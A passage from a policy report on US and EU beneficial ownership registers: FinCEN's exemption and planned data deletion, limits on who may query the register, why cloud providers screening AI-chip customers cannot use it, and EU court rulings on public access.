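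It is less clear when FinCEN will delete the data. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) describes a plan to purge it by February 2027. But KPMG's *CTA Beneficial Ownership Info BOI Reporting FinCEN Final Rule* (2026) found no specific timeframe for the deletion, and the February date may only be the cutoff for which filings will be deleted. If FinCEN plans to delete everything filed up to that date at once, it can't finish before then.

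There was no public sign by early December 2026 that FinCEN had completed the deletion. It has said that it will post a notice on its website when it finishes. Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues point out in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* that FinCEN won't confirm individual deletions, so a company can't check on its own data before the notice appears. In *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the law firm Sidley thought it unclear whether FinCEN had even started.

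Two lawsuits aim to stop the deletion. On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon (No. 6:26-cv-02359) to strike down both rules and halt the deletion, which they argue would break federal record-keeping laws. Kaminsky (2026) reports in *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* that two county prosecutors also sued in November to prevent the loss of roughly 15 million company ownership records. If each record belongs to a different company, fewer than half of the 32 million companies had filed before the Treasury stopped requiring it.

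If the states win, American companies may have to report again. The deletion would make that harder because companies that had already filed would have to start over.

### The arguments for and against the exemption

The Treasury's main argument is about cost. FinCEN estimated in 2022 that companies would spend $21.7 billion on labor for initial reports in the first year, or roughly $680 per company, and $3.3 billion a year after that. With the cost of updates included, the five-year average was $8.9 billion a year. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called this a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said the Treasury was removing it without compromising national security.

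Supporters in Congress also raise privacy concerns. *Davidson Applauds FinCEN Final Rule Ending BOI Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the office of Rep. Warren Davidson, complains that even volunteers who ran homeowners' associations had to file, and that the Act did little to catch criminals. Privacy is a better argument than cost for deleting the data, because companies have already paid for the reports they filed.

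The states reply that criminals put money into shell companies to hide their names, and that state investigators need ownership data to trace it. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said Congress had decided to crack down on anonymous shell companies and the administration had reversed that decision on its own (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). The Treasury answers that Congress gave the Secretary the power to exempt whole classes of companies. The outcome of the lawsuit will probably depend on whether that power extends to nearly every company the Act was meant to cover.

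There is little evidence on whether the register helped catch criminals. It had been open for only 14 months when the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies, and court orders had suspended the filing deadline for most existing companies. Neither Davidson's verdict nor the states' warnings are based on a complete set of data that investigators had time to use.

The security argument has a more obvious weakness, since the exemption depends on where a company was formed and not on who owns it. A foreign criminal who registers a Hong Kong company in Delaware must report, but he can avoid this by forming a new Delaware company, which is cheap and quick. Honest foreign companies that open a US branch are therefore more likely to be in the register than people who want to hide.

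Banks are another source of ownership information, because FinCEN's separate customer due diligence rule still requires them to identify the beneficial owners of many corporate customers. FinCEN has called this requirement an important safeguard, but it is loosening it too. Since February 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may limit these checks to a customer's first account, cases where it has reason to doubt its information, and cases where its own risk procedures call for a check. FinCEN also has to revise the rule further. Financial advisers already face widening gaps in their client data, according to *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026). Cloud providers can't see the banks' files.

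### Four cloud customers

The table shows how the changes affect four kinds of corporate customer, assuming that none of the older exemptions applies.

| Customer | Original rule | Rule in December 2026 | What the register would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company with a Chinese parent | Had to report | Exempt | An old report, if the company filed one and FinCEN has not deleted it |
| Foreign company that has registered in a US state | Had to report | Must report | Company details and non-US beneficial owners |
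| Foreign company renting directly from abroad | Did not have to report | Does not have to report | Nothing |
| US start-up | Had to report | Exempt | An old report, if the company filed one and FinCEN has not deleted it |

#### The Delaware company with a Chinese parent

Suppose the Shenzhen company with five equal shareholders sets up a Delaware subsidiary to rent chips. None of the five holds 25 percent, so under the original rule the subsidiary would have reported the people with substantial control, including its own chief executive and probably whoever in Shenzhen could replace that person. The report wouldn't have named the Shenzhen company as the parent, but a Chinese passport and a Shenzhen home address would have been a strong reason to ask about a parent company.

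A US subsidiary formed today files no ownership report. If the subsidiary filed in 2024, the Shenzhen executive's details may still be in the database, but FinCEN will probably delete them. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN plans to remove information associated with American companies, as far as practicable, and that would include the subsidiary's filing. The Treasury's own announcement concentrates on data about US persons, and the executive is not one.

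The 2024 BIS proposal would make cloud providers look into the foreign owners of Delaware companies, which is awkward when the federal government is giving up its own record of those owners.

#### The foreign company that has registered in a US state

The Singapore customer would have to report if it opened an office in California and registered there. It would give its name, place of formation, tax number and a US address, which could be just that of the agent who accepts legal papers for it. It would also have to name Ms A, who owns 40 percent and lives in Singapore, and anyone else outside the United States with substantial control over it.

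If Ms A were an American citizen, the company would leave her out of its report. An investigator reading the report couldn't tell that an American held 40 percent of the company, or how much the named owners held between them. The report would be accurate but could mislead the investigator about who was in charge.

FinCEN may also delete some foreigners' data by mistake. It plans to treat a US driver's license as a sign that somebody is a US person, but many foreigners who live in the United States have one. If FinCEN relies on the license alone, it could delete the records of foreign owners whom companies still have to report.

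The older exemptions apply to foreign companies too. Once the Singapore customer had more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in sales in the United States, it could stop reporting.

#### The foreign company renting directly from abroad

Companies usually register in a US state when they open an office or hire staff there, but renting American servers over the internet doesn't normally require registration. If the Singapore customer had no US office, the register would not have covered it even under the original rule, and the same is true of any foreign customer of an overseas data center.

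This gap matters more for cloud providers than the exemptions do, because most of the foreign customers that the 2021 presidential order and the November 2026 export rule are aimed at never had to report to FinCEN. For these customers, a provider has to look for ownership data in their home countries.

#### The US start-up

Two American founders who set up a Delaware company in January 2025 would have had to report themselves within 30 days. If an investor later acquired 25 percent of the company, they would have had to report that investor within 30 days of the deal. They no longer have to report anything, regardless of how much computing they rent.

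For most start-ups this is a small loss, because the founders are easy to identify and have no reason to hide. It matters more when a company lies about who owns it. If a foreign owner paid two Americans to pose as founders, the original rule would have required the company to name that owner, and a false report would have been a federal offense. The founders could have lied to FinCEN as well, but today they can hide the owner without lying to anyone in government.

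### What the states collect instead

States could in principle fill the gap because American companies are formed under state law, but most collect too little information. To create a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware, a founder files the company's name and the name and address of an agent who accepts legal papers for it, but doesn't have to say who the owners are.

New York came closest to a substitute with its LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The state law borrowed definitions from the federal Act so that companies would not have to learn a second set of rules. As a result, when FinCEN exempted American companies, the exemption carried over to New York's law. The legislature passed a bill in 2025 to give the state its own definitions, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

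The law therefore took effect only for LLCs formed outside the United States and registered to do business in New York. They must report their beneficial owners to the state or file a statement claiming an exemption. The law has never applied to corporations. Of the four customers, it can apply only to the foreign company registered in a US state, which is also the only one that still reports to FinCEN.

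*FinCEN Permanently Ends BOI Reporting for U.S. Companies* (Jean-Newman, 2026) reports that ownership requirements remain in force in a handful of states. The District of Columbia's rule is broader than New York's and includes American companies. It requires companies that form or register there to name anyone who owns more than 10 percent, directly or indirectly. At that threshold, a Delaware subsidiary of the Shenzhen company would have to name all five shareholders, but only if it did business in the District. It could rent chips from an office in nearby Virginia without naming any of them.

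## Who may query the US register

Cloud providers can't search the US register, even with the customer's consent. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, FinCEN may disclose ownership reports only to recipients that Congress listed in the Act. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023), the rule that sets the conditions for each group of recipients, took effect on February 20, 2024. Its text was unchanged in July 2026, according to *Availability of beneficial ownership information reported under this part* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

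| Who may ask | For what purpose | What they need | What they may do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | National security, intelligence or law enforcement | An agreement with FinCEN, and specific written reasons for each request | Use it for that activity; give it to a court, the parties to a case or the Justice Department |
| State, local and tribal law enforcement | A criminal or civil investigation | An agreement with FinCEN, and a court's authorization | Use it in the investigation; give it to a court, the parties to a case or another such agency that may prosecute |
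| Foreign investigators, prosecutors and judges | An investigation, prosecution, national security or intelligence activity | A US agency to make the request, and either a treaty or FinCEN's decision to trust the country | Use it as the treaty allows or, without a treaty, only for the stated purpose |
| Banks and other financial institutions that must check their customers | Complying with rules on money laundering, terrorist financing or national security | The company's documented consent | Use it for those checks; show it to their regulators |
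| Regulators of those institutions | Supervising the checks | An agreement with FinCEN | See what the institution saw, for supervision only; refer cases to the Justice Department |
| Treasury staff | Official duties, including tax administration | Internal Treasury procedures | Share it within the Treasury for the same purpose; refer cases to the Justice Department |

Federal agencies have the most freedom to search the register. FinCEN planned to let them run broad searches and see a company's past and current reports. In return, an agency must log every request, audit its own use each year, and have its head personally certify twice a year that its safeguards comply.

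FinCEN originally wanted state and local agencies to send it a copy of a court order and a written justification with each request. It dropped both requirements after commenters objected that the Act requires only a court's authorization and that the paperwork would delay investigations. A state or local agency now certifies that a court has authorized the request and describes what the court allowed. A judge, magistrate or court clerk can give the authorization, but being a lawyer is not enough to let a prosecutor give it.

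FinCEN designed a much narrower service for banks. A bank would enter one company's name and tax number and receive that company's current report. The bank couldn't search by person, so it couldn't find out which other companies Daniel owned. Banks also can't store the data in China, Russia or certain other countries, or make it available to anyone there.

### Penalties for misuse

Anyone who knowingly discloses or uses register data without authority faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, plus a criminal fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The criminal maximums double to $500,000 and ten years if the person is also breaking another federal law, or if the misuse is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Congress set lower criminal penalties for a company owner who lies to the register, who risks a fine of up to $10,000 and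 up to two years in prison.

The offense extends beyond officials and bank staff because FinCEN's rule covers information that a person obtained "directly or indirectly" from the register. If a cloud provider's compliance officer got Alder's entry from a friend at a bank and knowingly used it to review Alder's order, both could face prosecution.

### Why a cloud provider doesn't qualify

The closest category for a cloud provider is financial institutions. To use it, a business must be a financial institution and have a legal duty to check its customers. FinCEN's final rule defines that duty broadly, including requirements "to safeguard the national security of the United States" that make it reasonably necessary to know who owns a customer. If BIS finalized its 2024 proposal, the duty to identify cloud customers' owners would probably fit this definition.

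But a cloud provider would still not be a financial institution under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The act's list of financial institutions includes banks, casinos and dealers in precious metals. The Treasury can add businesses that do similar work or whose cash transactions are useful to investigators, but renting out processors doesn't fit either description well.

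Even businesses on that list had no guarantee of access, because the Act says FinCEN "may" disclose data to them. FinCEN decided to start with banks, credit unions, securities and futures brokers, and mutual funds. It put off a decision on casinos and money transmitters because their data security rules were less uniform.

Alder's consent wouldn't give the provider access to Alder's entry, because consent is an extra condition for financial institutions and doesn't let a company choose who sees its entry. Alder can tell the provider who its owners are, and could send a copy of any report it had filed. But the provider couldn't ask FinCEN whether the copy was genuine or whether Alder had since filed a different one.

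The cloud provider couldn't use a bank's access either. A bank may have a contractor search the register on its behalf, but the contractor can't reuse the results for itself or its other clients. If one screening firm worked for both Alder's bank and the provider, the firm would have to keep the bank's search results out of the provider's file.

Congress would have to amend section 5336(c)(2)(B) of Title 31 to fix this, because the list of recipients is in the Act and FinCEN can't change it by rule. The simplest amendment would admit cloud companies that have a legal duty to look into their customers' owners. Like banks, they could query the register only with the customer's consent and only to carry out that duty. Congress would also need to extend the Act's confidentiality clause to cloud companies' staff, and FinCEN would have to set security standards for the companies.

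Congress would have to decide which duty qualifies a company to query the register. The 2024 proposal is not in force, while the November 2026 export rule already requires overseas data centers to investigate ownership. Classifying cloud providers as financial institutions is an alternative, but it could also impose duties designed for banks, such as reporting suspicious transactions.

### Whether BIS could search on a provider's behalf

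BIS has a much better claim to access. An agency qualifies based on its activities, and FinCEN defines national security activity to include protecting against "threats to the safety and security of the United States." Keeping advanced chips from Chinese military users seems to fit this definition easily. When BIS investigates a suspected export violation, it could also rely on the law enforcement purpose.

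FinCEN said that vetting companies for government contracts or foreign aid might count as national security activity, depending on the facts. It settles such questions when it negotiates an agreement with each agency. By the same reasoning, BIS could probably look up a customer while deciding on a license application for a data center. Routine searches on every large cloud customer would be harder to justify, because BIS would have to give specific reasons for each request and limit what it asked for.

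BIS would first need access to the register. A federal agency must request access and sign an agreement on protecting the data, according to FinCEN instructions reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's *FinCEN updates FAQs on accessing beneficial ownership information*. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) reported in June that the Treasury had granted access to six law enforcement agencies and was reviewing other agencies' requests as needed. If BIS isn't one of the six, it would have to apply.

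Suppose BIS does have access, and the Singapore customer has registered a California office and filed a report. If the provider asked BIS whether the report names Ms A, BIS normally couldn't answer, because a recipient may not share register data unless an exception applies. The exceptions for federal agencies mainly cover their own staff, courts, parties to a case and the Justice Department.

An agency may also share data with its contractors, though only with those working on the activity for which it requested the data. Large cloud companies often have government contracts, but a company that hosts the Commerce Department's email would not qualify on that basis.

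A more flexible exception lets FinCEN authorize other disclosures in writing if they further one of the permitted purposes, and its wording doesn't rule out private recipients. For example, FinCEN said it would consider requests from banks that wanted to share data with other lenders in a joint loan. FinCEN could arguably let BIS warn a cloud provider about a customer in the same way.

However, FinCEN doesn't seem to have intended this exception as a way around the list. It wrote that an agency receiving data through the exception would have to meet the same requirements as one that asked FinCEN directly. If FinCEN applied those requirements to private companies, a cloud provider would not meet them.

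BIS could still act on what it found without revealing any names, by refusing a license or telling the provider that a transaction needed one. Even that warning might let the provider guess what was in the report, so BIS would be wise to agree on the wording with FinCEN first. The provider would then know that it had a problem customer, but not who the owner was.

### How banks check owners without the register

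Banks, unlike cloud providers, may query the register, but they still find out who owns a company by asking the company. When a company opens an account, FinCEN's 2016 customer due diligence rule requires the bank to identify each individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing it.

The bank must also verify these people's identities, for example from a passport. It may generally accept the company's word that they are the owners, unless it knows something that casts doubt on this. If Alder named Clara, the bank would verify Clara's identity from her passport and might never learn about Daniel.

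Congress meant banks to use the register to confirm what customers told them, and it ordered FinCEN to revise the 2016 rule to take account of this access and remove duplicate work. A bank could then have compared Clara's name on Alder's form with the name Alder had reported to the government. This would have caught customers who gave the bank and the government different answers, but not those who gave both the same false one.

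FinCEN first proposed letting banks use register data only to comply with the 2016 rule. Banks also use ownership information to screen for sanctions, rate customers' risk and spot suspicious transactions, and one commenter said that banks would be unlikely to use the register at all under such a limit. FinCEN allowed these uses in the final rule, but did not require banks to consult the register or to report discrepancies between an entry and their own files.

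#### The rollout

FinCEN planned to open access in five phases, with federal agencies first and banks last. As of April 2024, the timetable was a pilot for a few federal agencies that spring and access for banks in spring 2025, according to The Tax Adviser's *Updated FAQs provide details on timing of the phase-in of BOI access*.

Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* reports, citing GAO, that FinCEN completed only the first phase of granting access. Six federal law enforcement agencies got access, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the program and its March 2025 rule exempting most companies. The exemption may explain why searches stayed low, but it came five months after they fell. The nationwide court orders against the Corporate Transparency Act also came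 after the drop.

Another possible reason is that the register was still mostly empty. In May 2024, ICBA's *FinCEN planning pilot program on beneficial ownership info access* (2024) put filings so far at 1.7 million, about 5 percent of the 32 million companies that FinCEN expected to report. Most existing companies had until January 2025 to file, so an agent who looked up a company during the pilot would often have found no entry.

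State agencies were due to get access from the third phase onward, so they have probably never been able to search the register themselves. States are now suing to stop FinCEN from deleting the data, though their own investigators may never have used it.

#### The November 2026 proposal

ICBA, which represents community banks, had repeatedly asked FinCEN to drop banks' duty to collect ownership information, arguing that companies were now reporting it to the government. That argument became much weaker when FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed keeping the duty but revising it.

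WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes:

- Banks would not have to identify a company's beneficial owners again each time it opened another account. This would make permanent the relief that FinCEN granted in February.
- FinCEN would confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work in the United States when other risk factors justify it.
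- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue these numbers to people who have to file US taxes but can't get a Social Security number, including many immigrants.

The last two changes carry out an executive order by President Trump that links unlawful immigration to financial crime. WilmerHale called them politically controversial and warned banks that Congress, state authorities or a future administration might examine their reasons for collecting such information. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026), the Treasury described the second change more broadly, as letting banks obtain any additional information about owners that might help them reduce risk or address supervisors' concerns. Federal bank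 regulators, including the deposit insurer FDIC (2026), have welcomed the proposal. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

None of the three changes would alter who counts as a beneficial owner or give banks access to the register. Under the first, if Daniel bought Alder after it opened its first account, the bank could open a second one without asking about owners again, unless it had reason to doubt its records. A cloud provider that accepted Alder's bank account as evidence of a recent ownership check could therefore be relying on information that was years old.

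### Whether the register should be open to more private users

Supporters of a closed register point out that it contains home addresses, dates of birth and copies of identity documents, mostly for owners of small businesses. One leak could expose millions of people to identity theft. Congress listed a "secure, nonpublic database" among the Act's purposes (U.S. Code (2023)). FinCEN had to build the system to the highest federal security standard for unclassified data, which is meant for information whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm.

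Every additional group of users creates more places where data can leak. FinCEN counted over 300,000 financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, with very different levels of security. In June 2026, GAO found that the Treasury was still developing policies to protect the data from unauthorized use, although the pilot had given only six agencies access.

Cloud providers raise a further concern because some compete with their customers. Several of the largest build their own AI models and invest in AI start-ups, and they could use the register to learn who owns or controls a rival. FinCEN barred banks from using register data to find new clients or make ordinary lending decisions. Cloud companies would need similar limits and someone to enforce them.

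One commenter on the access rule asked FinCEN to open the register to journalists, campaign groups and eventually the public, to bring it into line with global standards. Others wanted access for real estate professionals, who have to deal with rules on foreign ownership of farmland. FinCEN replied that the Act didn't allow it to disclose data to journalists, campaign groups or the public, and it added no new categories of user.

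The privacy objections to public access are strong, but they are much weaker against letting a cloud provider look up one customer at a time with that customer's consent. An honest customer will already have given the provider its owners' names and addresses, so the search would reveal little new. If Alder had reported Daniel to FinCEN but named Clara to the provider, the search would expose Daniel, which is the purpose of the check. Alder might refuse consent, but the provider could treat the refusal as a warning sign. There are also far fewer cloud companies renting out thousands of AI chips than there are banks, so FinCEN would have fewer new users to supervise.

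Access would have little practical benefit today. It would mainly help with the roughly 20,000 foreign companies that still have to report, and even their entries leave out American owners.

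## The EU court ruling against public registers

For a few years, a cloud provider could look up the beneficial owners of many European companies online without giving a reason, because the EU required its member states to open their registers to everyone. On November 22, 2022, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, struck down that requirement because it violated owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Some countries closed their registers to the public almost at once.

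### From legitimate interest to open access

An EU directive sets requirements that each member state then writes into its own law. Directive 2015/849, the fourth on money laundering, required member states to make companies formed on their territory obtain accurate, current information on their beneficial owners, and to hold that information in a central register. Three groups would have access:

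- public authorities and financial intelligence units (agencies like FinCEN that analyze suspicious transactions), without restriction;
- obliged entities, the banks and other businesses that EU law requires to check their customers, when carrying out those checks;
- any person or organization that could demonstrate a legitimate interest.

The third group could see at least an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of the stake.

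The directive didn't define "legitimate interest", so countries interpreted it differently. In Germany, a tax justice group asked the registry about the owners of three entities it suspected of tax avoidance and money laundering. According to Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0*, the registry found a two-page explanation insufficient in one case and asked for a journalist's ID in another, although the group wasn't working on a media story. The group got the data only after supplying more information.

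Directive 2018/843, the fifth on money laundering, dropped the earlier condition on access and opened company ownership data to "any member of the general public". The Court's judgment, *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), quotes the lawmakers' reasons. They expected public access to let journalists and campaigners examine the data, help investigators, including those outside the EU, and deter criminals. They also wanted anyone who might do business with a company to know who owned it, and a cloud provider needs this information about its corporate customers.

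Countries could make users register online and pay a fee. They could hide an owner's details in exceptional circumstances, for example if publication created a disproportionate risk of kidnapping or blackmail. They could also go beyond the minimum and publish details such as an owner's full date of birth or contact information.

Luxembourg, where many international groups have holding companies, published more. Suppose Birch Holdings, Alder's parent, was a Luxembourg company and had truthfully reported Daniel's ownership. Under a January 2019 law, the provider could have found Daniel's name, full date and place of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake on a website. It wouldn't have needed to log in, and Daniel wouldn't have known about the search.

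### Who sued

Two cases reached the Court of Justice from Luxembourg. In the first, a real estate company called YO asked Luxembourg Business Registers, which runs the register, to hide the details of its beneficial owner, known in court as WM. The registry refused in November 2019. WM then sued, saying that WM often had to travel for business to unstable countries with high crime, where public data on WM's companies could lead to kidnapping, violence or death. The registry replied that WM's circumstances weren't exceptional.

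The other claimant, a company called Sovim SA, argued that opening the register to everyone violated its owner's fundamental rights, whether or not that owner was in particular danger. It asked for an exemption only in case that argument failed.

The Luxembourg District Court referred both cases to the Court of Justice. WM's case raised questions about what counts as an exceptional circumstance or a disproportionate risk. The Court of Justice did not answer them, because it accepted Sovim's broader argument and struck down the rule to which WM wanted an exception.

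### How the Court reasoned

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that public access interfered with the rights to private and family life and to the protection of personal data, under Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It made no difference that the data concerned business activity, or that much of it was not sensitive.

The Court considered the interference serious for three reasons. Register entries could reveal a good deal about a person's wealth and the countries, industries and companies they had invested in. Anyone could read the entries, including people who were merely curious about someone's finances. Once users had copied the data and passed it on, an owner would find it difficult or impossible to prevent abuse.

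A serious interference can still be lawful under Article 52 of the Charter, but only if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, pursues an objective of general interest and is proportionate. To assess proportionality, the Court examined whether public access helped achieve the objective, whether it was strictly necessary, and whether the benefit justified the harm. The Court found that the interference had a basis in law and did not damage the essence of either right.

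#### The objective

The Court accepted that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing is important enough to justify even a serious interference. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had also relied on the principle of transparency in the EU treaties. The Court rejected this argument because that principle exists so that citizens can hold public institutions to account, and the owners of private companies are not public institutions. Transparency about them therefore needs some further purpose.

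The judges agreed that public access helped prevent money laundering, because greater transparency makes companies less attractive to criminals.

#### Whether public access was necessary

The directive failed the second part of the test, strict necessity. An interference is strictly necessary only if no milder measure could reasonably achieve the objective just as effectively. The legitimate interest condition of 2015 was an obvious candidate for such a measure.

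The European Commission, which had proposed the 2018 change, said the condition had caused practical difficulties because countries had no common definition. When the judges asked at the hearing whether it had considered writing one, the Commission said it had decided against it because any definition would be hard to apply and might lead to arbitrary decisions. The Court held that difficulty in defining who should have access did not justify giving access to everyone.

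The Court found that the people open access was supposed to help have a legitimate interest in the data, so they could use the register under the 2015 condition. They include journalists and civil society organizations connected with fighting money laundering, people who want to know a company's owners because they may do business with it, and financial institutions and authorities that are involved in fighting such crimes and don't already have access. The lawmakers had also said that open access "can contribute" to fighting the misuse of companies, but the Court held that this didn't prove it was strictly necessary.

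#### Whether the benefit justified the harm

Although that finding was enough to decide the case, the Court also found the measure disproportionate. The directive gave the public access to "at least" certain details and let countries add others, so owners could not tell from it what might become public. The judges considered this too vague for such a serious interference.

The judges also reasoned that fighting money laundering is mainly the job of public authorities and of businesses, such as banks, that have specific legal duties, and both already had access. Opening the register to everyone else made the interference considerably more serious than in 2015, and any added benefit didn't make up for that. Optional safeguards, such as online registration and exemptions, were not enough. Fixing the words "at least" would not have saved public access, because this second objection would have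 remained.

The Commission pointed to *Manni*, a 2017 judgment on rules requiring the publication of details about companies' legal representatives. The Court answered that those rules served a different purpose and covered different personal data. Its ruling therefore did not affect ordinary company registers, where a provider might find Alder's directors or learn that Birch is its shareholder.

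### What fell and what survived

The Court's press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), describes the interference as "neither limited to what is strictly necessary nor proportionate to the objective pursued." The ruling is narrow. It invalidated Article 1(15)(c) of the 2018 directive insofar as the provision required countries to give every member of the public access to company ownership data in all cases.

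| Who wants the data | 2015 directive | 2018 directive | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authorities and financial intelligence units | Unrestricted access | Unrestricted access | Unrestricted access |
| Obliged entities | Access for customer checks | Access for customer checks | Access for customer checks |
| Everyone else | Access with a legitimate interest | Open access | No right to open access; the Court treated legitimate interest as the milder alternative |

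After the ruling, companies still had to report their owners, and countries still had to keep central registers. It was less clear what had replaced the invalid provision. In *Court of Justice of the European Union stops public access*, the Austrian law firm Binder Grösswang considered whether people could rely directly on the 2015 wording, and recommended that a registry that received a request on that basis ask the Court for another ruling.

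### Whether the Court was right

Critics argue that the Court compared open access with a legitimate interest test that worked well in theory. The Commission warned of arbitrary decisions, but the judges didn't examine how often registries had made them. Binder Grösswang pointed out that arbitrary decisions about access would themselves violate the Charter. The anti-corruption group Transparency International said authorities couldn't uncover every scheme without journalists and activists, and that the benefits of open registers were only just becoming visible when the Court closed them.

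Requiring a justification for each request also limits what people can discover, because they need a reason to be interested in a company before they can see who owns it. With open data, a researcher can start from a person's name and find companies that nobody had yet suspected.

DLA Piper (2022) read the Court's list of legitimate users as clearly including parties to transactions with EU companies. Almost anyone can be a potential customer or supplier, so on a generous reading, requiring users to show a legitimate interest might exclude few people while delaying everyone.

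The best defense of the ruling is that lawmakers already had a milder measure, which limited access to people with a legitimate interest, and abandoned it as awkward without trying to define it properly. A government that limits a fundamental right has to show that the limit is necessary, so the lack of evidence about the benefits of open registers counted against the directive. Most owners in a register are not suspected of anything, and they can't get their data back after someone copies it. Even a generous legitimate interest condition makes users identify themselves and state a purpose, which should discourage a blackmailer more than a supplier. In *New CJEU case law against excessive disclosure*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells related the judgment to another in which the Court limited the release of bidders' commercial information in public procurement, so the Court wasn't protecting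 only company owners.

The Court had the better legal argument, because the Commission admitted that it had considered a common definition and chosen not to propose one. The critics' practical objection also proved correct, since some registries later refused access to people the Court had said should have it.

### Which registers closed

Luxembourg suspended access to its register on the day of the judgment. According to the law firm Luther (2022), it shut out professionals such as banks, insurers and auditors as well as the public, although the Court had not changed obliged entities' access rights. The suspension therefore temporarily interrupted customer checks that EU law required.

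Access for professionals returned, but the public website stayed closed. According to Mondaq's *Legality of the use of information on beneficial owners*, journalists could apply for access through an agreement with the national press council, and companies could arguably obtain extracts of their own entries. If they could, the cloud provider could have asked Birch for an official extract, which is better evidence than Birch's own statement. Luxembourg later passed a law giving access to people with a proven legitimate interest, such as journalists and nonprofits, according to A&O Shearman's *Luxembourg adapts its RCS and RBE legislations after CJEU ruling*.

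The Netherlands also suspended its register, according to AKD's *Temporary suspension of the UBO register following a Court of Justice ruling*, and Austria ended public access within days. Several countries began deciding requests for access case by case. Malta rejected requests from at least one media outlet and one civil society organization, according to Transparency International. Journalists in Cyprus paid the fee but didn't get the owners' names.

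The Court struck down an EU obligation to publish ownership data, but it didn't consider whether a country could publish the data for some other reason. Estonia and Latvia kept their data open by relying on laws other than the money laundering directive, and Transparency International recommended that other countries do the same.

The judgment also had effects outside the EU. Tax Justice Network's *Finally the European Court of Justice cracks down on trusts* (2026) reports that some British offshore territories have dropped plans for public registers, and that many more EU countries have closed theirs since 2022. The network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, calls the ruling a "disaster".

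### The Italian trust companies

In 2022, the Court treated legitimate interest as an acceptable alternative, but nobody had asked it whether that condition was lawful. A group of Italian trust companies later raised that question.

These companies manage assets for clients under a contract called a trust mandate (*mandato fiduciario*). As Kanstinger (2026) explains in *ECJ*, the client remains the owner, but the trust company administers the assets in its own name. If the assets are shares, the trust company's name appears in place of the client's, much as Clara's appears in place of Daniel's.

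EU law requires countries to register the beneficial owners of trusts and of legal arrangements with a similar structure or functions. The 2018 directive never opened these entries to everyone, and members of the public had to show a legitimate interest to see them. Italy classified trust mandates as similar to trusts, so the companies had to report the people behind the mandates. The companies sued in the Regional Administrative Court of Lazio, lost, and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

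Italy's Council of State suspended the register through orders in May and October 2024 and referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. According to A&O Shearman's *Beneficial Ownership Register* (2026), Italy had in practice been letting almost anyone see company owners for a fee. While the case was pending, the government tightened the rules to follow a 2024 EU directive. Since January 9, 2026, private applicants have needed a "direct, concrete and current" legal interest and documented evidence that a company's beneficial owner differs from its legal owner. A provider that suspected Clara was a nominee would need evidence of this before it could use the register to find Daniel.

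The Court of Justice ruled on May 21, 2026, in *Across Fiduciaria and Others* (C-684/24) and *Unione Fiduciaria and Others* (C-685/24), that access based on a legitimate interest is compatible with Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, according to its press release, *Anti-money laundering* (2026). The Court also held that Italy could treat trust mandates as similar to trusts even though the client keeps ownership. The Court's summary in *Monthly case law digest May 2026* (2026) explains that putting property in the trust company's name creates a "veil effect" that can hide the client.

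The judges applied the same test as in 2022 and reached the opposite result. They found that access for people with a legitimate interest interferes considerably less with Charter rights than access for everyone, and still adds outside scrutiny. They also said that limiting access to authorities and obliged entities would undermine the fight against money laundering. This makes it hard for a country to argue that the Charter requires it to exclude journalists and other private users altogether.

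The trust companies did win one point. Italy lets its chambers of commerce decide whether to hide an owner's details because of a risk such as kidnapping. The Court allowed this, but said that an owner whose request is refused must be able to ask a judge for temporary protection, which Italian law didn't provide. Otherwise the chamber could release the data before the owner's appeal was heard. The Council of State must still decide the Italian case in line with these answers.

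Campaigners differed over how much the ruling achieved. Giulia Cantalupi of Transparency International EU welcomed it, telling Courthouse News it was an important signal to governments writing new access rules. The Tax Justice Network thought it merely confirmed what the 2018 directive already provided for trusts and did nothing to undo the 2022 judgment.

### Access for export control or security purposes

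In its 2022 judgment, the Court said that journalists and civil society organizations must be connected with fighting money laundering, but it set no such condition for people who want to know a company's owners before doing business with it. On that wording, a cloud provider deciding whether to accept Alder's order could claim a legitimate interest in Birch's entry simply because Alder wants to become a customer.

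The 2026 judgment makes that reading harder to defend. The Court said an applicant's interest must be linked to fighting money laundering or terrorist financing. According to Kanstinger, an interest linked to fighting the crimes that produce the laundered money also qualifies. The case was about trusts, but the 2015 condition for companies used the same term and served the same objective.

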